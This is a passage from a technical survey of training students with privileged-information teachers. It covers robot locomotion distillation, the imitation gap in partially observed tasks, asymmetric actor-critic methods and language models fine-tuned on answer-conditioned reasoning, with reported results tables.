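1. An encoder μ compresses the privileged input into a code of eight numbers, z_t = μ(e_t).
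2. A controller π chooses the action from the robot's current state, its previous action and the code: a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t). It learns together with μ by reinforcement learning.
3. An estimator φ predicts the code from the last half-second of states and actions. It learns by minimising ‖ẑ_t − z_t‖², where ẑ_t is its prediction.

The real robot uses only the policy π and the estimator φ. The estimator works because a motor command moves a leg differently depending on the load, the motors and the ground. During the estimator's training, the simulated robot walks using the estimator's own predictions, which are random at first, so the data include many stumbles.

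The table gives success rates in simulation, in conditions that ranged slightly beyond those in training.

| Controller | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Receives the true code | 76.2 |
| Receives the estimated code (RMA) | 73.5 |
| Trained without privileged information | 62.4 |
| Estimates the 17 original numbers instead of the code | 56.5 |
| RMA with the estimator removed | 52.1 |

RMA scores 2.7 points below its teacher, which has privileged information, and 11.1 points above a controller trained without that information. With its estimator removed, RMA does worse than that controller, presumably because it learned to rely on the encoded privileged information that the estimator approximates.

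Estimating the 17 numbers themselves also works poorly. Kumar and colleagues point out that different combinations of factors can affect the robot's movements in the same way, so the robot's history is not enough to tell them apart. Telling them apart is unnecessary, because the code only has to lead to the right action.

On a real A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg, the full system carried loads of up to 12 kg with a high success rate. Without the estimator, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kg. The full system also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and descended steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although it had not trained on stairs. The indoor comparisons used at most five trials per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

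In all these cases, the student can infer most of the information it needs from the current image or the effects of its recent actions. When it cannot, the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises using either a cautious general strategy or more sensors.

### How the method works on current robots

Recent systems still use a teacher and a student that remembers past observations, but they often also train the student with reinforcement learning. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the student estimates privileged information from its last 100 observations, much as Lee and colleagues' student did, and then continues training on the task reward.

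Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues (2026), in *ViSiR-Parkour*, measured the value of these components on a four-legged robot that jumps gaps and climbs over obstacles. The teacher receives exact terrain heights around the body and feet. The student receives images from two depth cameras, which record the distance to each point in view, and it has a network with memory. It learns from the teacher's actions and the task reward at the same time. These are success rates in simulation, in percent:

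| Student | Familiar terrain | Unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3 | 52.6 |
| Imitation only, no reward | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| Imitation gradually reduced to zero | 73.1 | 40.7 |
| No memory | 42.3 | 23.4 |

Memory made the largest difference, because the cameras do not show the ground under the hind feet and the robot has to remember seeing it earlier. Reward helped most on unfamiliar terrain, where it let the student learn actions that worked even if they differed from the teacher's. But when the weight on imitation fell to zero, the robot lost its symmetrical gait and often turned when it should have gone straight. *Counterfactual Video Generation Enables Scalable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) also keeps some imitation to the end of training, with final weights of 0.9 on the reinforcement learning loss and 0.1 on the imitation loss.

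Missing information can make a student more flexible than its teacher. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025), the teacher receives the current stage of the task from the simulator. The simulator's rules do not allow a return to the first stage, so the teacher may be unable to recover if the robots drop the object late in the task. The student can start again because it infers the stage from its own observations.

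The teacher can also be an ordinary program. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), an AI model writes programs that read the exact positions of objects in the simulator and control the robot with normal commands. Training on the programs' demonstrations raised the success rate of π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions, from 0% to 53%. The 0% is the model's score before this training, so the gain does not isolate the effect of the teacher's access to exact positions.

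### Missing information and inaccurate simulation

A robot's student can fall short of its teacher for two reasons: it lacks the teacher's information, and the real world differs from the simulator. Testing the student in both places separates the two losses:

teacher in simulation − student on the robot = (teacher in simulation − student in simulation) + (student in simulation − student on the robot)

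The first difference comes from the information gap and from anything the student could have learned but did not. The second is the simulation gap, which affects robots whether or not they had a teacher. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a test of robot arms, every controller succeeded more often in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. This was partly because the real plastic bin weighed far less than the simulated one and was easier to knock out of place.

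Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, give figures for comparing the two gaps. They trained a robot arm to lift a cube, push a T-shaped block into position and insert a peg into a hole. Some controllers learned from images by imitating a teacher that saw the simulator's state, while others learned from the same images by reinforcement learning without a teacher. Both groups had the same network design and computing budget. The table gives success rates in percent.

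| Task | Imitation: simulation | Imitation: real arm | Direct: simulation | Direct: real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube | 96.4 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Push block | 93.6 | 30.0 | 99.3 | 76.7 |
| Insert peg | 78.5 | 23.3 | 82.3 | 66.7 |

Since no teacher can score above 100%, the information gap is at most 6.4 points for pushing the block and at most 21.5 points for inserting the peg. The simulation gap is larger, at 63.6 points for the block and 55.2 for the peg, so a developer who tested these students only in simulation would miss most of the loss.

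The two gaps depend on the training method. The directly trained controllers received the same images but lost only 22.6 and 15.7 points on these two tasks when they moved to the real arm. Marangola and colleagues also changed the conditions in the simulator, for example by making objects heavier or shifting the camera's view. The imitating students lost about 42% of their success rate under these changes, compared with 14% for the directly trained controllers. Imitation seems to have produced behaviour that works in the training conditions but fails more easily outside them. The real-world figures come from 20 or 30 trials of each method's best training run, but the differences on the two harder tasks are too large to be due to chance.

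Better sensing can reduce the simulation gap without any change to the teacher. Real depth cameras produce noisy images with missing patches. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of handling these flaws on a real robot, using the same teacher, student network and training terrains. A student trained on artificially corrupted depth images succeeded in 55.0% of trials. A second student was trained on clean images, and a separate network computed clean depth images for it from the real cameras' output. It succeeded in 88.3% of trials. Both students always succeeded on stairs, but on a single row of stepping stones the first always failed and the second succeeded in 80% of trials.

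Distillation can also take place in the real world, which avoids the simulation gap at that stage. *ReDOA* (2026) attaches trackers to real objects so that the teacher knows their positions, while the student learns from camera images. Because the trackers are visible in the training images but absent in deployment, the method has to correct for this difference.

### Whether a teacher is necessary

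Marangola and colleagues' results seriously challenge two-stage training, but they do not show that privileged information is unnecessary. Although the robot has no teacher to imitate in their direct method, the critic still receives the simulator's full state during training.

One reason for using a teacher has been to reduce the computing resources needed to learn from images. *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation* (2026) notes that producing depth images for thousands of simulated robots at once takes a lot of graphics memory, so it trains its teacher on simulated laser scans and uses depth images only for the student. Marangola and colleagues save resources in another way, by using an existing image-recognition network and leaving it unchanged during training.

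*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) warns that a controller may struggle to learn complex behaviour from reward alone when its privileged critic sees far more than it does. Marangola and colleagues tested three tasks with one robot arm, and the students they used for comparison learned only by imitation. It is still unknown how direct training would compare with Wang and colleagues' mixture of imitation and reward.

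## Agents that imitate a teacher acting on facts they cannot see

The walking robots could infer the hidden facts from their own recent movements, without taking extra actions to gather information. In many other tasks, the student has to look around, ask or test something first, which a teacher that already knows the facts never demonstrates.

### Teachers that never search

Weihs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task called the poisoned doors. An agent faces four doors. The first opens only with a fixed code and always gives a reward of 1. The other three open without a code. In each episode, one of these three, chosen at random, gives 2 and the other two give −2. The agent cannot tell these three apart, so its best strategy is to learn the code by trial and error and open the first door every time.

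The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student that imitates it best copies its average behaviour, so it opens one of the three free doors at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. The teacher never enters the code, so the student cannot learn to enter it from the teacher's examples. Reinforcement learning afterwards does not easily fix this, because the student must first unlearn its habit and then enter the right code by chance, which is practically impossible when the code is long.

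A second task, the lighthouse, shows how the averaging affects behaviour over many steps. An agent that can see only a short distance starts in the middle of a line from −N to N, with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn round if the goal was not there. But wherever neither end is in view, the teacher goes left half the time and right the other half, so a student that imitates it chooses a direction at random at every step.

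Suppose that N is 10 and the agent sees one position to each side. It must get nine positions from the start to see an end. The sensible student does this in 9 steps, while a random walk takes 9² = 81 steps on average. Both then need another 10 steps on average to reach the goal, so the average totals are 19 and 91 steps.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see. Students did almost as well as possible when the teacher saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

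The same problem occurs in current models that answer questions about images. *Look Before You LEAP* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied students whose teacher received an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image. The evidence filled a median of 1.1% of the student's visual input and 68% of the teacher's. The students learned to answer as confidently as the teacher, which had no need to zoom. The original model used its zoom tool on every question. After training with one of four published methods, students used it on 7.1% to 58.7% of questions and answered "yes" to false claims about the image 14 to 28 percentage points more often.

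### Learning to drive from human recordings

The teacher can also be a person. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from recordings of human drivers in six American cities. The drivers used their eyes and ears, so they could react to a horn, but they had blind spots. The simulated agent receives a road map and the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles that the car's sensors recorded. Either can therefore have information the other lacks.

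Grislain and colleagues first tested imitation in a 13 × 13 maze. When the teacher could see the goal from anywhere and the student could see only nearby cells, the student never learned to explore. When both had the same view, wide or narrow, the student quickly learned to perform as well as possible. The failure therefore came from the difference in views, not from the narrow view itself.

The driving tests widened the difference by hiding everything outside a small area around the car. They compared pure imitation with imitation plus a small penalty for each moment the agent spent in a collision or off the road. The table gives the percentage of drives in which each happened at least once.

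| What the agent sees | Collision: imitation | Collision: with penalty | Off road: imitation | Off road: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Within 6 metres | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| Within 4 metres | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
| 120° cone, up to 4 metres | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |

Restricting the view did surprisingly little harm. Reducing it to a four-metre cone added only 2.9 percentage points to the collision rate, and agents with circular views drove off the road less often than those with the full view. Most of the collision rate was present even with the full view. Grislain and colleagues point out that this view still differs from a human's, which might explain those collisions, but so might ordinary weaknesses of imitation, such as small errors that add up.

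The penalty made driving safer in every condition. With the cone view, it hardly changed how many drives included a collision, but it cut the time spent in collision from 5.73% to 3.70%. With the full view, that time fell only from 5.06% to 4.80%. The agents trained with the penalty braked hard when a vehicle or the edge of the road came into view. They did not learn this reaction from the recordings of human drivers, who saw these things earlier and braked smoothly.

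### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A different failure affects models, such as language models, that predict each step from everything before it, including their own earlier actions. An informed expert's actions are evidence about the hidden facts, but the model's own actions are not, because it chooses them without access to those facts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that a model trained only to predict the expert does not make this distinction. It treats its own actions as if the expert had taken them, an error they call self-delusion.

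One example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A model learns to predict the expert's choices and then plays by itself, without being told which arm is best.

Let θ be the best arm, a the arm that the model pulls and o the result. The model's updated belief about θ is

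P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor counts the choice of arm as evidence. This is right for the expert's actions, but for the model's own actions the factor should be left out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the model set the action itself instead of observing it.

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The chance of this result is 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if it is not. All five arms started with a probability of 1/5, so the correct belief in arm 3 is now

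0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13

The deluded model also multiplies by the expert's probability of pulling arm 3, which is 0.6 if arm 3 is the best and 0.1 if it is not:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

The model has become more confident in arm 3 because of a failure. Suppose it pulls arm 3 a second time and loses again:

| | Deluded: belief in arm 3 | Deluded: chance of pulling it next | Correct: belief in arm 3 | Correct: chance of pulling it next |
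|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| After two losses | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Each loss on arm 3 doubles the deluded model's odds that arm 3 is the best, when it should divide them by three. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, a deluded model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. Two of their three deluded runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with the correct rule came to favour the best arm.

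The proposed solution is to let the student act during training and then ask the expert what it would have done at that point. The expert's answer becomes the target, while the student's own action stays in the history. Since the student's actions in this data are unrelated to the hidden facts, the student learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about those facts. The procedure is much like DAgger and requires the expert to be available during training. Recordings are not enough, because they do not show what would have happened after an action that the expert did not take.

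This removes the false confidence but does not teach the student to search. Although the student can learn from the results of its actions, it still chooses only among actions the expert might take.

Ortega and colleagues expect the same delusion in language models that continue a text they have partly written, when the hidden variable is something like the writer's intention. The effect is small if the rest of the text makes the intention clear. Otherwise, the model can come to treat its own guess as certain, which causes the leakage described earlier.

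### Imitating only where imitation is possible

If a reward is available during training, the student can use it where the teacher is no help. ADVISOR, Weihs and colleagues' method, decides separately in each situation how much to rely on each. It trains an additional "auxiliary" policy that sees what the student sees and does nothing but imitate the teacher. Where this policy reproduces the teacher's action, the student can evidently imitate it too. The student's loss in situation s is

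w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement learning loss

with w(s) = exp(−α d(s)), where d(s) is the KL divergence between the teacher's choice and the auxiliary policy's, and α is a constant. In the lighthouse, the auxiliary policy gives the teacher's direction a probability of 1/2 when no end is in view, so d = log 2 and w = 2^(−α). If α is 5, for example, imitation gets a weight of only 1/32. Once an end comes into view, the auxiliary policy can predict the teacher, and the weight increases to almost 1.

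On the poisoned doors, ADVISOR earned the best possible reward of 1. Plain reinforcement learning earned 0, imitation earned −0.59, and the best earlier method combining imitation and reward earned −0.17. Each figure is the expected result of the best of ten random settings for that method.

Weihs and colleagues also tested ADVISOR in realistic indoor simulations. An agent trained with it reached given coordinates in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. When the agent had to find an object of a given type, it learned faster than the alternatives but ended slightly below reinforcement learning, at 29.9% against 31.6%.

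ADVISOR needs a reward as well as a teacher, although a variant that learned from recorded demonstrations also did very well in some grid tasks. The weight measures whether the student can predict the teacher's action, but not whether that action is good for a student that knows less. If the teacher always walks past a signpost because it knows the way, the auxiliary policy can predict this perfectly, so ADVISOR will train the student to walk past it too.

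LEAP, a method from Dai and colleagues, rewards the search itself. The student chooses a region of the image to enlarge, and LEAP scores the choice by its overlap with the region that the teacher saw. It also trains the student to zoom more readily on the kinds of question that it gets wrong without zooming. Across six benchmarks, LEAP's average score was higher than that of an earlier distillation method by 5.49 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.49 points for one with 9 billion. The smaller model used its zoom tool on 87% of questions. Because the teacher's crop comes from the student's own image, one correct zoom gives the student everything the teacher had. LEAP depends on this advantage, which is unusual.

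### Setting a price on exploration

Often there are demonstrations but no reward. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, consider an agent in front of two doors, with gold worth 10 behind one and a tiger worth −100 behind the other. The agent can listen for the tiger, which costs 1. The expert knows where the gold is and never listens, so its imitator opens a door at random and averages −45. An agent that listens first, if its hearing is perfect, gets 10 − 1 = 9. (These figures leave out the small discount for later rewards.)

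The demonstrations show that gold is good and tigers are to be avoided, but they contain no information about the cost of listening. Vuorio and colleagues conclude that the developers have to supply this information as a prior, meaning an assumption made before seeing the data. Their method, BIG, has three stages:

1. It infers from the demonstrations which rewards the expert was probably pursuing, taking into account that the expert knew the hidden facts.
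2. It adds the developers' prior on the reward for exploratory actions such as listening.
3. It trains a policy in a simulator to earn as much of this combined reward as possible without knowing the hidden facts.

The agent does not copy the expert's actions at all. It learns the expert's goal and works out its own way to achieve it.

The result depends on the prior. If the prior sets the value of exploring too low, the agent opens a door after little or no listening. If it makes listening worth as much as finding the gold, the agent listens forever. Between these extremes, the prior need not be exact. In the example, one perfectly reliable listen is worthwhile at any penalty below 55, since 10 − 55 equals the −45 from guessing. In a larger grid with the same choice of doors, a range of priors led to about as much exploration as a hand-written reward. Without the prior, the agent started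 by choosing a door at random.

BIG does not need a reward signal, but developers have to know in advance which actions count as exploration and roughly how large a penalty each carries. In the experiments, the agent also had the correct rule for updating its beliefs about the hidden facts, a rule it would have to learn in a realistic task.

### Changing the teacher

Developers who train the teacher themselves can make it behave in a way that the student can copy. In RAIL, Mammadov and colleagues do this by controlling what reaches the teacher's policy. One encoder network turns the teacher's observation into a code, and a second does the same for the student's. Training makes the two codes match when the observations come from the same moment and differ otherwise. A fact that only the teacher can see does not help the codes match, so the encoders tend to leave it out.

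The teacher's policy receives only the code from the teacher's encoder and learns by reinforcement learning. At deployment, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's, and the policy stays the same. When the code leaves out the private facts, the teacher has to search, as the student does.

In the Corners task, the agent has to reach one of four corners of a grid, and only the teacher's observation includes the target corner. Mammadov and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the target corner from the teacher's code. It was right 25.4% of the time, no better than chance, although it could predict the agent's position perfectly.

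The table gives the students' success rates in percent. TunnelVision is the grid of obstacles described earlier, and CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. SITT is an earlier method that penalises the teacher for actions that the student cannot copy.

| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded runs | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| DAgger | 38 | 15 | 84 |
| SITT | 37 | 74 | 49 |
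| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| RAIL | 100 | 100 | 98 |

DAgger helped greatly in *Learning by Cheating*, where the camera showed most of what the teacher knew. It helps little on the two grid tasks, because a teacher that never searches gives the same unhelpful advice wherever the student goes. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's observations, all the imitation methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, so the missing information explains the failures.

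Reinforcement learning solves the first two tasks without a teacher, so they do not show that a teacher is useful. The evidence for RAIL comes from CollectHealth and from a simulated running robot, where RAIL scored 2,510 and reinforcement learning scored 1,824.

RAIL works only if reinforcement learning does not change the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let it change them, the encoders began to pass on private facts that improved the teacher's score, and the student's success in Corners fell to 28%. RAIL also requires paired observations from the same moments, and it cannot use a fixed expert, such as a human driver. It does not guarantee that the student can follow the teacher exactly.

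*Racing the Clock* (2026) limits the teacher's knowledge more directly. It compares a planner that knows where objects are with one that has to search for them room by room, and uses each to train a navigation model.

### Giving the hidden state only to the critic

Another solution is to stop imitating and use the hidden state only in the critic. The student (the "actor") chooses actions based on its history, h, which contains everything it has observed and done. The critic may also receive the true state of the environment, s. After each step, training computes

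δ = reward + γ V(after) − V(before)

where V is the critic's prediction of future reward and γ slightly discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, the student becomes more likely to repeat the action. The developers discard the critic after training, so the student never depends on the hidden state.

Giving the critic only the state can go wrong, even though the state determines how the environment will behave, because the state does not include what the student has found out. Baisero and Amato (2021) showed this in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. In one of their test tasks, the agent comes to a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and it can learn which is which by first visiting a priest.

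Suppose that heaven is worth 1 and hell −1, and that half of the agent's runs include a visit to the priest. At the fork, an agent that has made the visit can expect a reward of 1, and one that has not can expect 0. A critic that sees only the state cannot tell the two cases apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. Visiting the priest therefore does not raise the predicted value, and the detour appears to gain nothing. A critic that sees both state and history can predict 1 and 0, so the predicted value rises after the visit and the visit is credited.

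In general, the student needs the value of its history, V(h). A critic with extra information is unbiased if its predictions average to V(h) over the states that are possible given h. For a critic with state and history, this follows directly from the definition of an average:

V(h) = Σ_s p(s | h) V(h, s)

The equation no longer holds if V(s) replaces V(h, s). Baisero and Amato prove this with two histories that imply the same probabilities for the state but lead the student to act differently. The histories can therefore have different true values, but averaging V(s) over those probabilities gives the same value for both, so it is wrong for at least one. For a student with memory, V(s) is usually not well defined. For example, how likely the agent is to have visited the priest depends on how much time has passed, which the state need not show. The bias disappears if each observation fully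 reveals the state and the student acts on that observation alone.

Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. The state-only critic was competitive in one task, but in the others it failed, learned slowly or became unstable. The critic with state and history matched or beat the alternatives in all eight, and was the only one to solve either version of the heaven and hell task. The history-only critic is also unbiased, but it failed both versions, apparently because learning to interpret long histories was too difficult without the state.

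The additional input can make the critic's predictions more variable. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a critic with both inputs has the most variance in theory, but in practice performed about as well as the others in most tasks and usually better in the more complicated ones. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) analyses how quickly such methods learn when the critic is a linear function of its inputs.

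In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) proved that training can give the critic any signal that depends on the state, even one that doesn't reveal the whole state, without biasing the student's updates. In their experiments, carefully chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state.

A critic can only evaluate what the student tries. It will assign a high value to visiting the priest once the student has done so, but it does not help the student guess a long door code.

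### Choosing between distillation and reinforcement learning

Unlike in the examples so far, the student in many robot tasks does not have to search, but its observations still leave some doubt about the state. Song and colleagues studied this case by training a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid to walk or run using images. They compared DAgger, using a teacher that saw the exact state, to reinforcement learning without privileged information.

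When the simulated bodies moved predictably, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motors, and reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as the noise increased. Giving the student more past images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

The explanation uses a model in which each observation is misleading with a small probability δ. If the environment is predictable, earlier observations help correct a misleading one. The student becomes more certain over time, and its total loss from uncertainty stays roughly proportional to δ, even in a long task. If the state changes randomly, earlier observations soon become useless and the student keeps making mistakes. In the extreme case where each state is unrelated to the last, a 1% error rate gives a 63% chance of at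 least one mistake in 100 steps. Reinforcement learning uses the same observations but can learn actions that work reasonably well despite the uncertainty, while distillation keeps training the student to match a teacher that is certain of the state.

The comparison did not include a privileged critic, so it does not show which way of using the hidden state is best.

Song and colleagues also found that the best teacher for a task is not always the one trained for it. They distilled several teachers into students for an environment with a motor noise of 0.2, and some teachers trained with more noise produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. Training with more noise seems to make the teacher act similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two such states makes a smaller mistake. The extra noise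 brought no benefit in the predictable environment, where the student could identify the state almost exactly.

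## Training text written by a generator that knows the answer

A student language model is often trained on text written by a teacher model, and the simplest way to make that text correct is to put the answer in the teacher's prompt. The student then learns to produce the text from the problem alone.

Developers show the generator the answer mainly because hard problems otherwise yield few usable examples. The usual method is to sample many solutions and train on those that end in the correct answer. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, each usable example takes about a hundred attempts to produce, and a problem it never solves yields none. The data therefore come mostly from easy problems. A generator that sees the answer can write about any problem the developers choose, and its text nearly always ends with the correct answer.

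For example, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, wanted training text about 1,090 rare diseases. Their teacher model named the right disease in only 15.5% of test cases when it had just the case notes, so a filter for correct diagnoses would probably have discarded most of its text. They gave the teacher the confirmed diagnosis, asked for reasoning that connected the patient's symptoms to it, and obtained text for 18,388 cases.

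### STaR

An early form of the method comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They applied it to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training problem, following a few worked examples.
2. For each problem it gets wrong, the developers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes new reasoning that justifies it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalisation.
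3. The developers keep all the reasoning that ends in a correct answer, remove the hints and fine-tune the original model on the result.
4. They repeat the process with the new model.

Without the hints, the model stops improving once it solves no new problems, because the problems it fails provide no training signal. The table shows percent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

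| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Hints clearly helped on CommonsenseQA. They made little difference on GSM8K, where the run with hints also had ten more rounds of training. In a test on addition, hints let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it had to get good at short sums before it improved on longer ones.

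Zelikman and colleagues noticed that a correct answer does not guarantee good reasoning. A random guess on a question with five options is right one time in five. Some of GPT-J's explanations only asserted that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. GPT-J had little reasoning ability to lose, since it solved only 3% of the GSM8K problems before training. Later experiments with much stronger models got very different results.

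### How a visible solution changes the text

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long reasoning before it answers. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and gave it each problem with four different amounts of help. They also counted how often it used ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". The last column below is calculated from their figures.

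| Help in the prompt | Score | Length in tokens | Words of doubt | Words of doubt per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Written-up solution, without the reasoning behind it | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Solution the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

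Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by the conditional mutual information I(y\*; c | x), the amount that the added context c reveals about an ideal response y\* to the problem x. They argue that the more the context reveals, the shorter and more confident the text. They do not measure this quantity, and they establish only that the full solution reveals at least as much as either of the other two. The second row suggests a more specific explanation. There the model was given a written-up solution, which normally includes the final answer, yet it reasoned at almost its usual length. The text became short only when the prompt contained a complete line of reasoning to follow.

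One problem is to count the ways to place eight non-attacking rooks on squares of the same colour on a 9 × 9 board. Without the solution, the model considers the inclusion–exclusion principle, drops it, tries other ideas and finally finds that the white squares split into a 5 × 5 and a 4 × 4 block. Given the solution, it states the split and calculates the total, 40,320. Both texts are correct, but only the first shows how to find the split.

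Seeing the solution changed the model's uncertainty as well as its wording. The average entropy of its next-token predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 0.385 to 0.218. Kim and colleagues also asked the model to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, while leaving the solution in view. Its responses averaged 3,098 tokens and 31.4 words expressing doubt, far fewer of each than without the solution.

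### What the student learns from it

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct answers it had written without help and, separately, on 800 correct answers it had written while seeing the full solution. The table gives percentage scores on four sets of competition problems.

| Training text | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
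| Written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The second row shows that fine-tuning on the model's own work does little harm. Showing the solution therefore accounts for a loss of about 31 points on AIME24. Filtering for correct answers cannot prevent this loss, because every text in both sets is correct.

The informed texts were also about six times shorter, so this comparison does not show whether the damage came from their length, their confident style or the absence of any search for a solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested length separately in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had the model Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request for reasoning that leads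 to it. A student trained on the unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, while one trained on the informed solutions scored 78.9%. When the researchers cut each unaided solution to the length of its informed counterpart, keeping the correct answer, the resulting student still scored 95.0%, so length does not explain the loss in their experiment.

Style matters even when the generator has no privileged information. In an earlier paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues told models to proceed without expressing doubt and fine-tuned each one on 800 of its own correct answers. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell from 50.0% to 30.0%, and the 32-billion-parameter version's fell from 80.0% to 43.3%. However, the instruction may have changed the reasoning as well as the wording,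 because a model that is not allowed to express doubt has little reason to check a step or abandon an approach.

The clearest evidence of lost search comes from tests in which Lee and colleagues varied the instructions to a generator that could always see the final answer. When they told it to derive the result before stating it, the student scored 90.7% instead of 78.9%. Two neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%, about a point below training on text written without the answer. So most of the harm came from asking the generator to argue towards the answer.

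This appears to conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose prompt asked the model only to solve the problem correctly, but the difference may come from what each generator saw. Kim and colleagues' generator saw a full solution with its reasoning, while Lee and colleagues' generator saw only the answer. A neutral instruction may be enough when the generator has to work out the reasoning itself, but not when it can follow reasoning it was given.

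Lee and colleagues also found the effect in the students' own work:

- Of the informed training texts, 47.4% stated the final answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the unaided ones. The students copied this habit, with rates of 48.7% and 36.5% on test problems whose answers they had not seen. This is a form of leakage.
- The student trained on informed text reached no answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Its training texts were shorter, but its own texts were longer.
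- Even when both students finished, the one trained on informed text scored 9.5 points lower.

The drop in scores grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 27.2 points on AIME. Scores did not drop on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which may help explain why hints worked for STaR on CommonsenseQA.

Sometimes the student copies the phrases its teacher uses to cite the privileged information. Singh and colleagues' teacher often wrote "ground truth is" followed by the diagnosis. Their student saw only the case notes but did the same in 33.9% of test cases. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of these, and then usually gave that disease as its final diagnosis. The model's accuracy was 6.9% before training, 17.2% after training on the original text, and 19.6% when the phrase was deleted from the training text. Deleting the phrase does not remove any reasoning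 that works backward from the diagnosis. Singh and colleagues did not train a student on reasoning written without the diagnosis, so the net effect of showing the teacher the diagnosis is unknown.

### Penalising doubt directly

Kim and colleagues found similar losses with SDPO, a method of on-policy self-distillation (explained in the next section) in which the teacher is given the solution. They compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above their average.

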